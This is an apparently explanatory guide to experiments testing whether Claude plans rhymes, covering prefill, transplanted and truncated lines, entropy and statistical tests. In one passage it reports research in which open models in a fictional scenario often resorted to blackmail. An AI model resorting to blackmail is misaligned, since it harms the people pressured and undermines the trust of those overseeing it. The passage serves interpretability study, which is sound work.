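Some lines will end in the right sound even if Claude pays no attention to rhyme, and how often this happens depends on the rhyme family. Many English lines end in "day", "way" or "night", but very few end in "rabbit" or "habit", so a 10% hit rate might be close to chance for one family and well above chance for another.

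It is better to measure the chance rate for each rhyme family on Claude's own lines than to count the family's words in a dictionary, because writers use some words far more than others. Suppose an experimenter collects 30 lines for each of 20 rhyme families. For the "light" family, the other 570 lines show how often Claude ends on that sound when the prompt calls for a different one. Asking Claude for second lines that need not rhyme gives another estimate, with the advantage of keeping the subject the same.

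If the chance rate for a family is 4%, an experimenter who samples 60 lines should expect two or three hits. The probability of at least one is

1 − 0.96⁶⁰ ≈ 0.91

so an occasional rhyme is no evidence that Claude was aiming for it. The comparison has to be made family by family, because an average over all of them can hide one family that rhymes by accident all the time.

### How many lines to sample

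A confidence interval shows how uncertain a hit rate from a limited number of lines is. The textbook formula for a 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of lines. The formula fails when there are no hits. For 60 lines without a hit, it gives an interval from 0 to 0, which wrongly implies that a hit is impossible.

The Wilson interval avoids this. With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

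(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With no hits, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit simplifies to z²/(n + z²). For 60 lines the upper limit is 3.84/63.84, or about 6%. For 720 lines it is 3.84/723.84, or about 0.5%.

| Lines | Hits | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 0% to 6.0% |
| 60 | 30 | 37.7% to 62.3% |
| 720 | 0 | 0% to 0.5% |
| 720 | 360 | 46.4% to 53.6% |

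Zero hits in 720 lines would therefore show that a rhyme family with a 4% chance rate had fallen below that rate, but zero in 60 would not. Because default sampling trims rare tokens, the 0.5% limit applies to the lines the interface returns, and the model itself might give the rhyme a slightly higher probability.

Sixty lines per condition is enough to detect a large effect, like the one in the invented example of the planner, where an opening falls from 58% to 10% when the rhyme changes. Smaller effects need much larger samples. An experimenter needs about 385 lines per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40%.

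### One hundred samples are not one hundred couplets

These calculations assume that every line is independent evidence. If the question is about couplets in general, lines sampled from the same couplet are not independent. A hundred samples of one couplet show quite precisely what Claude does with that couplet but very little about what it does with others, because the rhyme may be unusually easy or the subject may lead to the rhyme word by association.

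Statisticians measure this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if lines from the same couplet are no more alike than lines from different ones, and 1 if they always give the same result. With m lines from each couplet and N lines in total, the effective number of independent lines is

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose ρ is 0.3, and the 720 lines come from 12 couplets with 60 lines each. The effective number of independent lines is 720/18.7, or about 39. Sampling more lines from the same couplets would hardly help, because the effective number for 12 couplets cannot exceed 12/0.3, or 40. Spreading the same 720 requests over 120 couplets, with six lines each, would raise it to 288.

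If 720 lines from 12 couplets contain no hits, the 0.5% upper limit on the hit rate applies only to those 12 couplets. For the share of all couplets on which Claude would ever produce a hit, the evidence is closer to 0 in 12, which has a Wilson upper limit of about 24%.

The couplet is usually the best unit of analysis. The experimenter measures the change between conditions for each couplet, then checks how consistent the changes are. If the required rhyme had no effect and each couplet were equally likely to move either way, at least 10 of 12 would move in the predicted direction only 1.9% of the time. This test ignores the size of the changes, but that also prevents a single strange couplet from deciding the result.

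### Fixing the criteria beforehand

An experimenter who has already seen the lines can find a reason to prefer almost any scoring rule. Three definitions of rhyme, two ways of handling missing words and two ways of handling repeated words give 12 possible scores for the same data. If each score had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 46%. Scores from the same lines overlap, so the true chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

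The experimenter should therefore write down the model version, prompts, couplets, number of samples and scoring rules before collecting the main data, and put a dated copy on a public registry, with the couplets withheld until the experiment is over. The number of samples is included because someone who keeps sampling until the result looks good will eventually get one that does. A small pilot is useful for finding problems with the prompts and the scoring program, as long as its couplets are excluded from the final result.

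Before running the test, the experimenter should also decide what result would count against planning. With 12 couplets, for example, 10 or more openings changing as predicted could count as evidence that the rhyme influences earlier words, six or fewer as a failure to find that influence, and seven to nine as inconclusive. People may disagree about the thresholds, but it is much easier to argue about them fairly before anyone has seen the results.

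## Starting Claude's line for it

With a prefill, an experimenter can write the first words of Claude's line and leave Claude to finish it. In an example from Anthropic's guide, the prefill names green as the model's favourite colour and stops at "because", so Claude has to justify a choice that was made for it. The same method can be used in a couplet, where Claude has to continue from the supplied opening and end the line on a rhyme. If Claude normally shapes its openings to suit the rhyme, an opening written for something else should make the rhyme harder to reach.

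Four experiments build on this idea, and all can run on Haiku 4.5, which still accepts prefill. In each, the user's message asks for a rhyming couplet, and the prefill contains the whole first line plus any words of the second line that the experimenter wants to fix. If the first line were in the user's message, the tokens that open Claude's answer would come between the two lines, whereas the carrot prompt had only a comma and a line break there. To let Claude write the second line freely, the experimenter ends the prefill at the comma. The carrot couplet is only an illustration here, since Claude may have memorised it.

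### Branching openings

The simplest experiment compares two openings for the same line. After the carrot line, the experimenter prefills "His hunger was like a" in half the requests and "His hunger was a powerful" in the other half. The experimenter collects at least 100 continuations of each opening and counts how many end in "rabbit", "habit", another rhyme or no rhyme.

If Claude writes "like a" to reach "rabbit", that opening should lead to "rabbit" more often than "a powerful" does. Equal rates would be evidence against backward planning on this couplet, because the choice of opening would not have helped set up the ending.

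As a control, the experimenter puts the same openings after a first line with a different rhyme, such as "He saw a carrot and had to take it". If Claude still writes "rabbit" after "like a", it is probably responding to the carrot and the comparison rather than the rhyme.

The two openings are not quite comparable. "A powerful" leaves room for little more than a noun, so the next word is often the last, and any link between the opening and that word covers a very short distance. "His hunger was a" is a better match for "His hunger was like a" because both leave several words to write.

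Even a large difference between the openings would not distinguish a planner from the word-by-word writer described earlier. A good rhyme after an awkward opening would not distinguish them either, since Claude can form a new plan after the opening. The experiment is mainly useful for checking the couplets. If the opening of a line doesn't affect its ending, that couplet is of little use in the other experiments.

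### Transplanted openings

A more informative test gives Claude an opening it wrote for one rhyme and has it finish the line with another. If Claude plans its rhymes, that opening should fit the new rhyme less well than an opening written for it, but if Claude only improvises, the two should work equally well.

Suppose one first line is "The lantern gave a steady light" and another is "The lantern gave a steady glow". After the first, Claude might write "It guided every ship at night". The opening "It guided every ship at" is easy to finish with "night", but after the "glow" line it needs a clumsier ending to rhyme, such as "sea below".

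The procedure has five steps:

1. Write pairs of first lines on the same topic with different rhymes. For each pair, add a third line that shares a rhyme with one of them, such as "The lantern made the harbour bright".
2. Let Claude write a second line for each, and cut every second line after the same number of words, whether or not it rhymed.
3. Give Claude each first line with its own opening, and again with the opening it wrote for the other rhyme.
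4. Where the third line shares the rhyme, also try the opening Claude wrote for that line.
5. Sample a new ending each time, then record whether it rhymes and how many words Claude added.

The experimenter should use each opening in both roles. The opening Claude wrote for "glow" is its own after the "glow" line and a transplant after the "light" line. An opening that is hard to finish then lowers both rates. The experimenter should sample at the default temperature, because at a temperature near zero Claude would tend to repeat the rest of its original line when given its own opening.

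The following results are invented:

| Opening | Lines that rhyme | Average number of words added |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's own | 92 of 100 | 1.6 |
| Borrowed, same rhyme | 88 of 100 | 1.7 |
| Borrowed, other rhyme | 71 of 100 | 2.9 |

The rhyme rate falls by 21 percentage points between Claude's own openings and those it wrote for the other rhyme. The 95% interval for a difference between two rates is

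(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

which here gives 0.21 ± 0.10, or a drop of about 11 to 31 points. The formula assumes that every line is independent, as it roughly would be with 100 different couplets. If the experimenter took ten lines from each of ten couplets, with the correlation of 0.3 from the earlier example, the interval would widen to about 1 to 41 points. Comparing the openings within each couplet would recover some of that precision.

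Part of the drop is unrelated to rhyme. Borrowed openings with the right rhyme also produced a four-point drop in this example, perhaps because they fit the first line's meaning less well. The remaining 17 points, with an interval of about 6 to 28, are the better estimate of the wrong rhyme's effect.

The number of added words matters because Claude may still reach a rhyme by making the line longer. If it did so every time, the rhyme rate would stay at 92% and only the extra length would show that the opening was a poor fit. A result would count against planning if neither measure changed and the interval was narrow enough to exclude a drop of, say, 10 points in the rhyme rate. The rhymes would have to be fairly difficult, though, since a writer can reach "day" or "way" from almost any opening.

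*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* contains a similar experiment on open Qwen3 models. Hanna and Ameisen steered each model towards a new rhyme, removed the last word of the line it wrote, and had the unsteered model finish that line. The model returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% when it finished a line it had written without steering. Hanna and Ameisen note that this gap is misleading because they used only couplets that the model had already rhymed successfully, which inflates the higher figure. An experimenter who discarded Claude's failed rhymes before cutting the lines would introduce the same bias.

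In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) transplanted written reasoning in much the same way. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer, and selected reasoning that led to that answer without mentioning the hint. They then moved the first sentence of the reasoning into a prompt without the hint, then the first two sentences, and so on, sampling 100 answers each time. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they moved more sentences, usually with a gradual rise, which showed that the reasoning carried the hint's influence.

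The same step-by-step approach would help with couplets. An experimenter could transplant the first two words of an opening, then three, then four, and see when the rhyme rate begins to fall. A choice made near the end of the line cannot influence its first two words, so a drop after transplanting only those two would be good evidence that the rhyme affects the line early.

A drop at any point would be evidence against pure improvisation, but it would not distinguish a planned word from learned habits about which openings suit which rhymes. The result also could not show where the model holds information about the rhyme. Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B can both write rhyming couplets, but *Where's the Plan?* found that Gemma came to rely on the newline for the rhyme, while Llama kept relying on the last word of the first line.

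### Cutting Claude's own line short

Truncation avoids borrowed text altogether. The experimenter takes a line that Claude wrote, keeps its first k words and samples the rest many times. The uncertainty about the last word is its entropy,

H(k) = −Σ pₖ(w) log₂ pₖ(w)

where pₖ(w) is the share of samples that end in the word w. The entropy is 0 bits if every sample ends in the same word and 1 bit if two words are equally common. In the earlier invented example, with "rabbit" at 60% and "habit" at 40%, it is 0.97 bits before the line begins and 0.36 bits after the opening "like a".

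The entropy will fall as k increases in almost any text. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* that the last few tokens of an answer depend heavily on the ones before them. A sentence that has reached "she stood in the pouring" will probably end in "rain", even if nobody planned it. A falling entropy curve is therefore no evidence of planning, and the planner and the word-by-word writer in the invented example have identical curves.

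The control is a set of second lines on the same subjects that don't have to rhyme. Rhymed lines will usually start with lower entropy because fewer words can end them, so it is fairer to compare the proportion of the starting entropy that remains after each word. If Claude plans its rhymes, this proportion should fall earlier in the rhymed lines.

If the entropy stayed near its starting value until the last word or two, the early words would not be narrowing the choice of ending, which would be evidence against a planned word. This applies only if the entropy starts well above zero. If it is low from the beginning, Claude may have a firm plan, or the rhyme may have one obvious answer.

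A sudden fall may not mark a decision. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues resampled GPT-3.5's answers from successive points in its text. On one question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely until the 34th token, when the model switched almost entirely to Mia Sara. They suggest that if such switches occur at unimportant words, the model may be choosing the answer as it writes instead of planning it. A sudden switch in a couplet is weaker evidence against planning, because a model that had planned both "rabbit" and "habit" as possible rhymes would also switch abruptly at a word that suited only one of them.

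Many sudden changes are only sampling noise. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to two open models and found that most fluctuations disappeared with hundreds of samples at each point, leaving a few real jumps. With 20 samples, the real jumps were hard to tell from noise by eye. The noise fell with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many. At 200 samples per point, two runs still differed on roughly 4.5% of the probability.

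For an eight-word line, taking 200 samples at each of eight points would require 1,600 requests. Rhyme words probably need more samples, since that study divided answers into only five categories and a line of verse can end in dozens of words. The researchers also smoothed their curves by pooling neighbouring points. When they had few samples, this helped as much as collecting several times as many. But smoothing gave no advantage at the largest jumps, which matter most in a search for decisions.

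Small samples also make entropy look too low. The average error is roughly

(m − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits

where m is the number of possible endings and N the number of samples. With ten possible endings, that is about 0.32 bits at 20 samples but only 0.03 bits at 200. The error is usually largest at the start of the line, when the most endings are possible, so a small sample can hide part of the fall.

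One line is not enough, because the entropy can rise where Claude chooses an unusual word. Only the average over many lines must stay level or fall as more words are fixed.

### Naming the ending first

An outsider cannot inject a "habit" feature into Claude, but can put the word in a prefill. The prefill begins with "Last word: habit", followed by the carrot line, and Claude then writes the second line. The word comes before the newline, so Claude can use it there, as it could use the features that Anthropic's team injected. The main difference is that Claude reads the label as text and may treat it as an instruction. The experimenter should run a small pilot to check that Claude takes "last word" to mean the end of the second line.

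The experimenter records how the line begins and how often it ends in "habit", then compares the openings with those of free lines that happened to end in "habit". As a control, the experimenter can replace the label with "Title: Habit", which keeps the word in the same place but doesn't make it the ending. If the openings change just as much, Claude is responding to the word's presence rather than writing towards it. The experimenter can also name "green" as the ending and see whether Claude gives up the rhyme, as 3.5 Haiku did under steering.

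A mismatch between the two sets of openings would be evidence against planning. Suppose Claude avoids "like a" in 90% of the lines where the prefill named "habit", but in only half of the free lines that ended in "habit". Claude would then know how to prepare for the word but often fail to when writing freely.

A match would be less informative, since the word-by-word writer's free lines ending in "habit" begin the same way as the planner's.

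Maar and colleagues call a plan explicit if it appears in the model's output and implicit if it exists only in the model's internal activity, so a stated ending is an explicit plan. Success would show that Claude can write towards a stated word, which the planning Anthropic described requires, but not that Claude chooses a word and writes towards it unasked.

The scoring program should record every position where the named word appears. When Jacopin injected words at the newline in small open models, the injected word usually became the first word of the line (in 703 of 720 samples under one set of conditions), and the rhyme did not change. If Claude likewise began its line with "Habit" and ended it with "rabbit", a program that only searched for "habit" would count a failure as a success.

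### Openings Claude would not have written

A forced opening may be something Claude would never have written, and then what Claude writes next may be weak evidence of how it normally writes. Truncation largely avoids this objection because Claude wrote every opening itself, after the same first line. Claude also wrote the transplanted openings, but for a different line. The objection applies most to openings that the experimenter invents and to the label "Last word: habit".

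Macar and colleagues call text "on-policy" if the model could plausibly have produced it at that point and "off-policy" if not. They tested the difference with four open models in a fictional scenario where the models often resorted to blackmail. They inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, for instance by expressing doubt, into the models' reasoning. Sentences from the researchers, from other models or from the same model in another context had almost no effect. The researchers also resampled the model at the point of insertion until it produced a sentence with the intended meaning. Those sentences had much larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail.

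The same model's sentences, when transplanted, failed to change the nearby reasoning in 28% of the blackmail cases, compared with 11% for resampled sentences. Having Claude write all the openings is therefore not enough to make them natural in their new places.

A reasoning model can ignore or contradict a sentence that does not belong, so foreign text tends to look less important than it is. In verse, it may also look more important than it is. Claude cannot easily take back the first half of a line, so an awkward opening is more likely to spoil the rhyme, which could look like a disrupted plan. The borrowed openings with the right rhyme guard against this mistake, since they are also foreign to the line.

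Foreign text could also distort an entropy measurement. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) compared five chat-trained models on one another's writing and found that each was less uncertain about the next token when processing its own. It also compared models of different sizes and found essentially no effect at about two billion parameters, but a reduction of 0.1 to 0.4 nats (roughly 0.14 to 0.58 bits) per token at about 70 billion. That is large enough to matter when the choice between "rabbit" and "habit" carries less than one bit. An experimenter who plotted entropy after transplants might therefore see a rise unrelated to rhyme.

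The best remedy is to select openings instead of inventing them. For the branching experiment, the experimenter can sample 500 free lines and use only openings that appear among them. An opening that appears in none of them probably has a true rate below 0.8%, and results that depend on it are less trustworthy. Common openings may not need a prefill, because the experimenter can group the free lines by how they begin.

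For transplants, the experimenter can use only those openings of "glow" lines that Claude also sometimes writes for "light". This discards the openings most closely tailored to "glow", so the drop will probably be smaller, but any drop that remains is more convincing. Punctuation, capital letters and line length should also match across conditions, so that the rhyme is the main difference between them.

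### Whether Claude notices the forced words

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published by Anthropic in 2025) tested whether Claude models can recognise a word that someone else put in their answer. Lindsey showed Claude a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and prefilled an unrelated answer, such as "bread". In the next turn, the user asked whether Claude had meant to say that, and Claude typically replied that it was an accident.

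Lindsey then repeated the test, but injected a representation of "bread" into the model's activity while it read the sentence, before the forced answer. Claude now often accepted "bread" as intentional and made up a reason for thinking of it. The experiment used 50 random pairs of sentences and words, and another Claude model judged whether each reply disowned the word.

Two controls make this result more persuasive. Neither injecting a different word nor injecting "bread" only after the forced answer had the same effect. The first control shows that the change was not just a reaction to being disturbed. Claude therefore seems, at least sometimes, to consult its earlier internal activity when it judges whether it meant a word. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly of the nine Claude models Lindsey tested, but the paper describes such abilities as highly unreliable.

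This supports the idea that Claude retains some record of what it was about to say, but the answer was a single word immediately after the prompt, so it is little evidence about whether Claude holds a rhyme in mind for a whole line. An outsider can also repeat only part of the experiment. If a prefill ended the carrot line in "habit" and Claude called this an accident, it might have consulted an earlier intention to write "rabbit", or it might just as easily have reread the line and judged "habit" unlikely. Lindsey could distinguish these possibilities only by altering the model's activity.

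Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, measured the ability without looking inside the models. They asked about harmless preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games, and kept the questions that a model answered the same way in all seven wordings. They then inserted an argument for the other option and asked the model whether any of its earlier words had come from someone else. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on the method, and never disowned text it had written.

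Noticing an insertion and resisting it were fairly separate. When the researchers prefilled the start of an answer, the case closest to a couplet, Opus 4.5 detected the insertion but went along with it in 28% of trials. In another 12%, it returned to its own preference without saying the words were foreign. Detection depended mainly on style, while resistance depended mainly on whether the text contradicted the model's preference. Few openings for a line of verse contradict a preference, so Claude will probably continue most of them even when it could identify them as foreign.

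These findings are another reason to take openings from Claude's own lines, since a model had more trouble detecting text that imitated its own responses.

Other evidence suggests that models are generally poor at recognising their own writing. In *Know Thyself* (2025), most models scored below a 90% baseline when asked whether they had written a passage, and rarely said that they had. When asked which of ten models had written it, they did little better than chance. The study presented those passages as samples to judge, whereas a prefill appears as part of the model's own answer, so the two sets of results do not necessarily conflict.

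To measure detection on the couplets themselves, an experimenter can copy the conversation once a line is complete and ask Claude whether someone else supplied any of the line's words. The experimenter should also ask this about free lines, to check for false alarms. If Claude identifies borrowed openings equally often whether they have the right rhyme or the wrong one, detection is unlikely to explain a difference between their rhyme rates.

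## Changing the required rhyme and when the model learns of it

Experiments that change only the prompt need no prefill, and in most of them Claude writes the whole line itself. Their weakness is that a new prompt changes more than the rhyme. Anthropic's team suppressed "rabbit" at the newline without changing the first line of the couplet. An outsider who replaces a word in that line changes the word's meaning, spelling and frequency as well as its sound, and also changes which poems the line resembles. Any of these changes could affect the next line, so most of the effort goes into controls that separate the effect of the rhyme from the others.

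### Same meaning, different rhyme

The basic design applies the earlier comparison of "had to grab it" with "had to take it" to the first four words of Claude's second lines. Four words are enough for a plan to show, but a rhyme chosen late would usually not have affected them yet. An effect this early is at least plausible, since Maar and colleagues give an example in which steering Gemma 3 27B towards another rhyme changed its preferred second word.

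English has many near-synonyms that rhyme with each other, which makes a control easy to build. Take three versions of a new first line:

- All night we heard the old ship groan
- All night we heard the old ship moan
- All night we heard the old ship creak

Replacing "groan" with "moan" changes the word but keeps the rhyme, while replacing it with "creak" changes both. If the rhyme doesn't influence the opening, the two replacements should affect it about equally. If Claude writes towards "alone" or "stone" after "groan" and "moan", and towards "weak" or "speak" after "creak", the openings after "creak" should differ more from those after "groan" than the openings after "moan" do.

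This works only if "creak" is as close in meaning to "groan" as "moan" is, and it may not be, since a ship that moans sounds sadder than one that creaks. The experimenter can have people who don't know the purpose of the ratings rate how close each pair is, and keep only the sets in which the non-rhyming word scores at least as well as the rhyming one. Asking for an unrhymed second line, as in the earlier check, helps here too, but Claude may rhyme anyway, so the experimenter should also score those lines for rhyme.

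### Testing whether the openings differ

Any two samples of lines differ a little by chance. A permutation test measures how often chance would produce a difference as large as the observed one. Suppose four lines after "groan" all begin with "And", and four lines after "creak" all begin with "Its". There are 70 ways to divide eight lines into two groups of four, and only two completely separate the "And" lines from the "Its" lines. If the prompts had the same effect, every division would be equally likely, so the probability of a complete separation would be 2/70, or about 2.9%.

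Most four-word openings will occur only once, so the experimenter needs a measure of how similar two of them are. A simple one is s, the number of words they share from the start before they differ, which runs from 0 to 4. The test then uses

T = (average s for lines from the same prompt) − (average s for lines from different prompts)

The experimenter pools the lines, shuffles their labels B times and recalculates T after each shuffle. The p-value is

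p = (1 + number of shuffles with T at least as large as the real one) / (1 + B)

With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) develops a test of this type for models that outsiders can only sample. It compares outputs by meaning, which suits an audit of medical advice but not this experiment, because two openings can mean the same thing and lead to different rhymes. Its advice to shuffle the lines rather than the similarity scores still applies, since scores that involve the same line are correlated. Shuffling reuses the lines already collected, so it requires no new samples.

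The experiment does not need a huge number of lines. *Model Equality Testing* (2024), which uses similar tests to check which model a company's interface is really serving, notes that in language a few tokens usually have most of the probability at each position.

The test assumes that if the two prompts have the same effect, every ordering of the pooled lines is equally likely. Claude's watermark could break this assumption by making lines from one prompt resemble each other. The comparison of "groan" with "moan" would have the same problem, which is another reason to include it.

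A small p-value for "groan" against "creak" shows only that the two prompts have different effects. With enough lines, even "groan" and "moan" would probably differ significantly. The evidence about rhyme comes from the sizes of the differences, so the experimenter should calculate T for both comparisons in each set and count the sets where changing the rhyme gives the larger value. With 12 sets, the earlier threshold of 10 would apply.

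Passing that threshold would count against pure improvisation. It would also make it unlikely that the model chooses its rhyme only near the end of the line, since the test uses only the opening. The model could still be planning a specific word, anticipating a family of rhymes, or drawing on a large stock of learned habits.

If the openings do not differ, Claude may be improvising, choosing its rhyme late, or storing a plan that it doesn't use until the last word. Rauba and colleagues stress that a test can miss a change its similarity measure doesn't capture. Here, s ignores everything after the first word that differs, so "And though the wind" and "But though the wind" count as completely different.

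### Taking away the favourite ending

If "carrot" is replaced with, say, "wallet", the subject no longer suggests "rabbit". This change becomes informative when the experimenter then repeats the swap of "grab it" for "take it". If the opening still depends on the rhyme, the association between carrots and rabbits cannot be the reason. If the dependence disappears, that association remains a good explanation for the original couplet.

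Forbidding the favourite rhyme word can help distinguish a planned word from a planned sound. If the prompt forbids "rabbit", the invented planner's rate of opening with "like a" should fall from 58% to 10%. The rate should stay near 58% for a writer that chooses the rhyme word late or plans only its sound.

Models do not always obey such a ban, however. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts that each had one natural single-word answer, and told it not to use that word. The model broke the ban in 5% of samples when it had originally had less than a 20% chance of giving the word, and in 44% when the chance had been at least 80%. Rana summarises the trend with the curve

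P(violation) = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76P₀))

where P₀ is the word's probability without the ban. A word that the model would choose 60% of the time would get through about 22% of the time. Individual prompts varied widely around the curve, and Claude may well be more obedient than this small model.

The experimenter should compare the openings of all the lines, including those that break the ban, because discarding those lines can create the result the experimenter is looking for. Suppose the invented word-by-word writer ignores the ban completely. Discarding the lines that end in "rabbit" leaves 4% of the original total that open with "like a" and 36% that open another way, so "like a" falls to 10% of the remaining lines, which is the rate predicted for the planner.

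Rana also measured the forbidden word's probability inside the model. When the model obeyed the ban, that probability still rose through the late layers and peaked at around layer 25 of 28 before falling. If Claude handles bans in a similar way, it could write a line that leads to "rabbit" and replace the word only at the end, which would look like a late choice. An unchanged opening is therefore weak evidence against a planned word.

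A changed opening is ambiguous too, because naming a word can prime the model to produce it. In Rana's experiment, the ban raised the word's probability in 27% of the prompts where the model failed and 13% of those where it succeeded. One control is to forbid "rabbit" only as the first word of the line, which names it without ruling it out as an ending. The experimenter can also avoid naming the word. For example, if Claude's usual rhyme for "groan" is "alone", asking for a one-syllable ending excludes it but leaves "stone", "bone" and "known".

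*Don't Say It!* (2026), a study of models playing the word game Taboo, compares three ways to forbid a word: telling the model not to use it, blocking its tokens during generation, and suppressing the concept in the model's internal activity. Outsiders can use only the first method on most Claude models. On those that accept prefill, they can imitate the second by removing the forbidden word from the end of a line, prefilling the rest, and sampling until a different last word appears. This keeps the start of the line as Claude wrote it before the ban. If Claude finds another rhyme more easily when the prompt includes the ban from the start, it has probably used that information to change the earlier words in the line.

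### Rarer rhymes and longer distances

An improviser depends on luck, and its luck should run out when few words rhyme. Suppose that each rhyming word has a 5% chance of making sense at the end of a given line. With r such words, the chance that at least one fits is

1 − 0.95ʳ

or about 87% for 40 words but only 14% for three. A planner can build the line around one of the three, so its success should fall much less. Its openings should also depend more strongly on the rhyme, because a rare ending needs more preparation.

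High success with rare rhymes would therefore be evidence against improvisation, provided that Claude doesn't succeed by adding words until something fits. It would give little evidence about whether Claude plans a word or a sound, because very few words share the sound. Overused pairs such as "milk" and "silk" remain a risk even with rare rhymes. A failure may only mean that Claude doesn't know a rhyme, so the experimenter should separately ask it for a single rhyming word and exclude the rhyme families where it can't supply one.

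Longer poems allow a cleaner test than synonyms do. Suppose the prompt supplies these two lines:

- All night we heard the old ship groan
- The captain would not leave the wheel

The experimenter asks Claude for two more lines. In half the requests, Claude is told to rhyme the third line with the first, and in the other half with the second. These schemes are called alternating (ABAB) and enclosed (ABBA), where matching letters mark lines that rhyme. The verse before Claude's line is identical in both conditions, and the instructions differ by only a few words.

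If the opening of the third line changes, the cause can't be a difference in meaning between two synonyms. But the scheme itself might affect Claude's style, perhaps because poets have used enclosed rhyme for more solemn verse. Reversing the order of the two supplied lines separates the effect of the scheme from the effect of the rhyme. The scheme should change the opening in the same way in both orders, but the effect of the rhyme should reverse, because the third line then has to rhyme with "wheel" where it previously had to rhyme with "groan".

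The same data show whether distance matters, because under ABAB Claude has to carry the rhyme past a line that ends in a different sound. If the rhyme influences the opening under ABBA but not under ABAB, Claude is not purely improvising, but it may prepare only for rhymes with the line immediately before. That would not contradict Anthropic's claim, which concerns adjacent lines.

### Telling Claude about the rhyme late

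If Claude uses the rhyme from the start of a line, it should do worse when it learns the rhyme halfway through. A conversation with two requests can test this without prefill. The first request asks for the opening four words of a line about a ship in a storm. The second asks Claude to finish the line so that it rhymes with "groan". The experimenter varies only what the first request reveals:

- In the early condition, it mentions that the finished line will have to rhyme with "groan".
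- In the late condition, it does not mention rhyme.
- In the misled condition, it names "creak" as the rhyme, and the second request changes this to "groan".

The second request gives Claude extra tokens to look for an ending, but equally so in every condition. The experimenter then compares how often the lines rhyme and how many words Claude adds to reach the rhyme.

If Claude purely improvises, or chooses its rhyme only near the end of the line, the three conditions should come out about the same. If the early condition does best and the misled condition worst, the rhyme has influenced the first four words. This pattern would appear whether Claude planned a specific word or only anticipated a rhyme family. The misled condition also tests whether a warning that some rhyme is coming leads Claude to write an opening that almost any word could finish. In that case, being told "creak" would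 help as much as being told "groan".

Asking for half a line and naming its future rhyme encourages Claude to plan. If the early notice helps, that would show that Claude can prepare for a rhyme, but not that it does so in an ordinary couplet. Finding no benefit, even for rare rhymes, would be stronger evidence, in this case against planning, because Claude would have failed to prepare even when encouraged to. Some open models might well show no benefit, since the Qwen3 models in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* deal with the rhyme only near the end of the line.

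### "A" or "an" before the rhyme word

The choice of "a" or "an" gives a small clue to the next word, so an experimenter can choose rhymes that need different articles. The first line might be "The farmer clears the field of rocks" or "The farmer works the hillside now", with an instruction to begin the second line with "And in the barn he keeps". The obvious endings are "an ox" and "a cow", respectively.

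If Claude writes "an" more often after "rocks" than after "now", the required rhyme influenced the article before Claude had written the rhyme word. Correct grammar in the finished line isn't evidence of looking ahead, because a model that improvises can write "a" and then choose a noun that suits it.

Researchers have good evidence that some open models choose articles this way in prose. Hanna and Ameisen gave five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the expected continuation is "an accountant". Of their 458 examples, 353 needed "a", so a model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time. They therefore scored the examples needing "a" and those needing "an" separately. Every model was right on more than 80% of the "a" examples. On the "an" examples, the two smallest models never predicted "an", the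 middle two did better as size increased, and only the 14-billion-parameter model was right more than 80% of the time.

They found features inside the models that represented the coming noun, such as "accountant", and were active before the article. When they set these features to zero on examples a model had got right, the probability of a correct "an" fell. When they raised the features to five times their normal activity on examples it had got wrong, the probability of "an" rose sharply. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct, presumably because the models write "a" by default and need the noun features only when "an" is correct. Amplifying randomly chosen features did not help.

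The features for a noun such as "accountant" seem to promote the right article, here "an", partly through other features rather than only directly. When Hanna and Ameisen repeated the changes while holding the model's other features fixed, the effects became much weaker, and amplification did harm as often as it helped.

The ability extends unevenly to other grammar. With the Spanish articles "el" and "la", recall for "la" never exceeded 60%, and changing the planned noun's features had little effect.

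Maar and colleagues found a similar influence in question answering, across 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They chose pairs of nouns that need different articles, such as "elephant" and "whale", and wrote 13 questions suggesting each noun. They used the average difference in a model's internal activity between the two sets of questions as a steering direction, and applied it at a single token near the end of new questions. Steering towards "whale" made "an" less common and "a" more common, and all 23 models shifted in the predicted direction. Steering sometimes changed the answer itself, but it produced the target noun much less often than questions written for that noun did.

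Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, studied three smaller open models and traced the choice of article to the sound of the next word. They could read a prediction of that word from the model's activity just before the article. Changing only the part of the prediction that represents a vowel or consonant sound reversed 84% to 90% of the article choices at the most effective layers. They kept only passages where the model predicted both the article and the next word correctly, which may be why these models look more capable than the smallest Qwen3 models.

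One-billion-parameter models can pass this test, so Claude probably would too, but passing may require looking only one word ahead, as with "an owl" and "a growl". The article also agrees with the next word, even if that isn't the rhyme word, so an adjective can hide the effect, as in "an old cow" and "a sturdy ox". Because models are biased towards "a", a rise in "an" is more informative than a rise in "a".

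An experimenter can learn slightly more by supplying the wrong article for the expected noun. When Hanna and Ameisen did this, the best models still produced that noun in 30% to 40% of cases. If the prefill is "And in the barn he keeps a", Claude might switch to "fox", or insert an adjective and write "a sturdy ox". If Claude often kept "ox" this way, that would suggest it had the word in mind rather than just the sound, though it could also have chosen "ox" after reading the "a", since oxen are more likely than foxes to be kept in barns.

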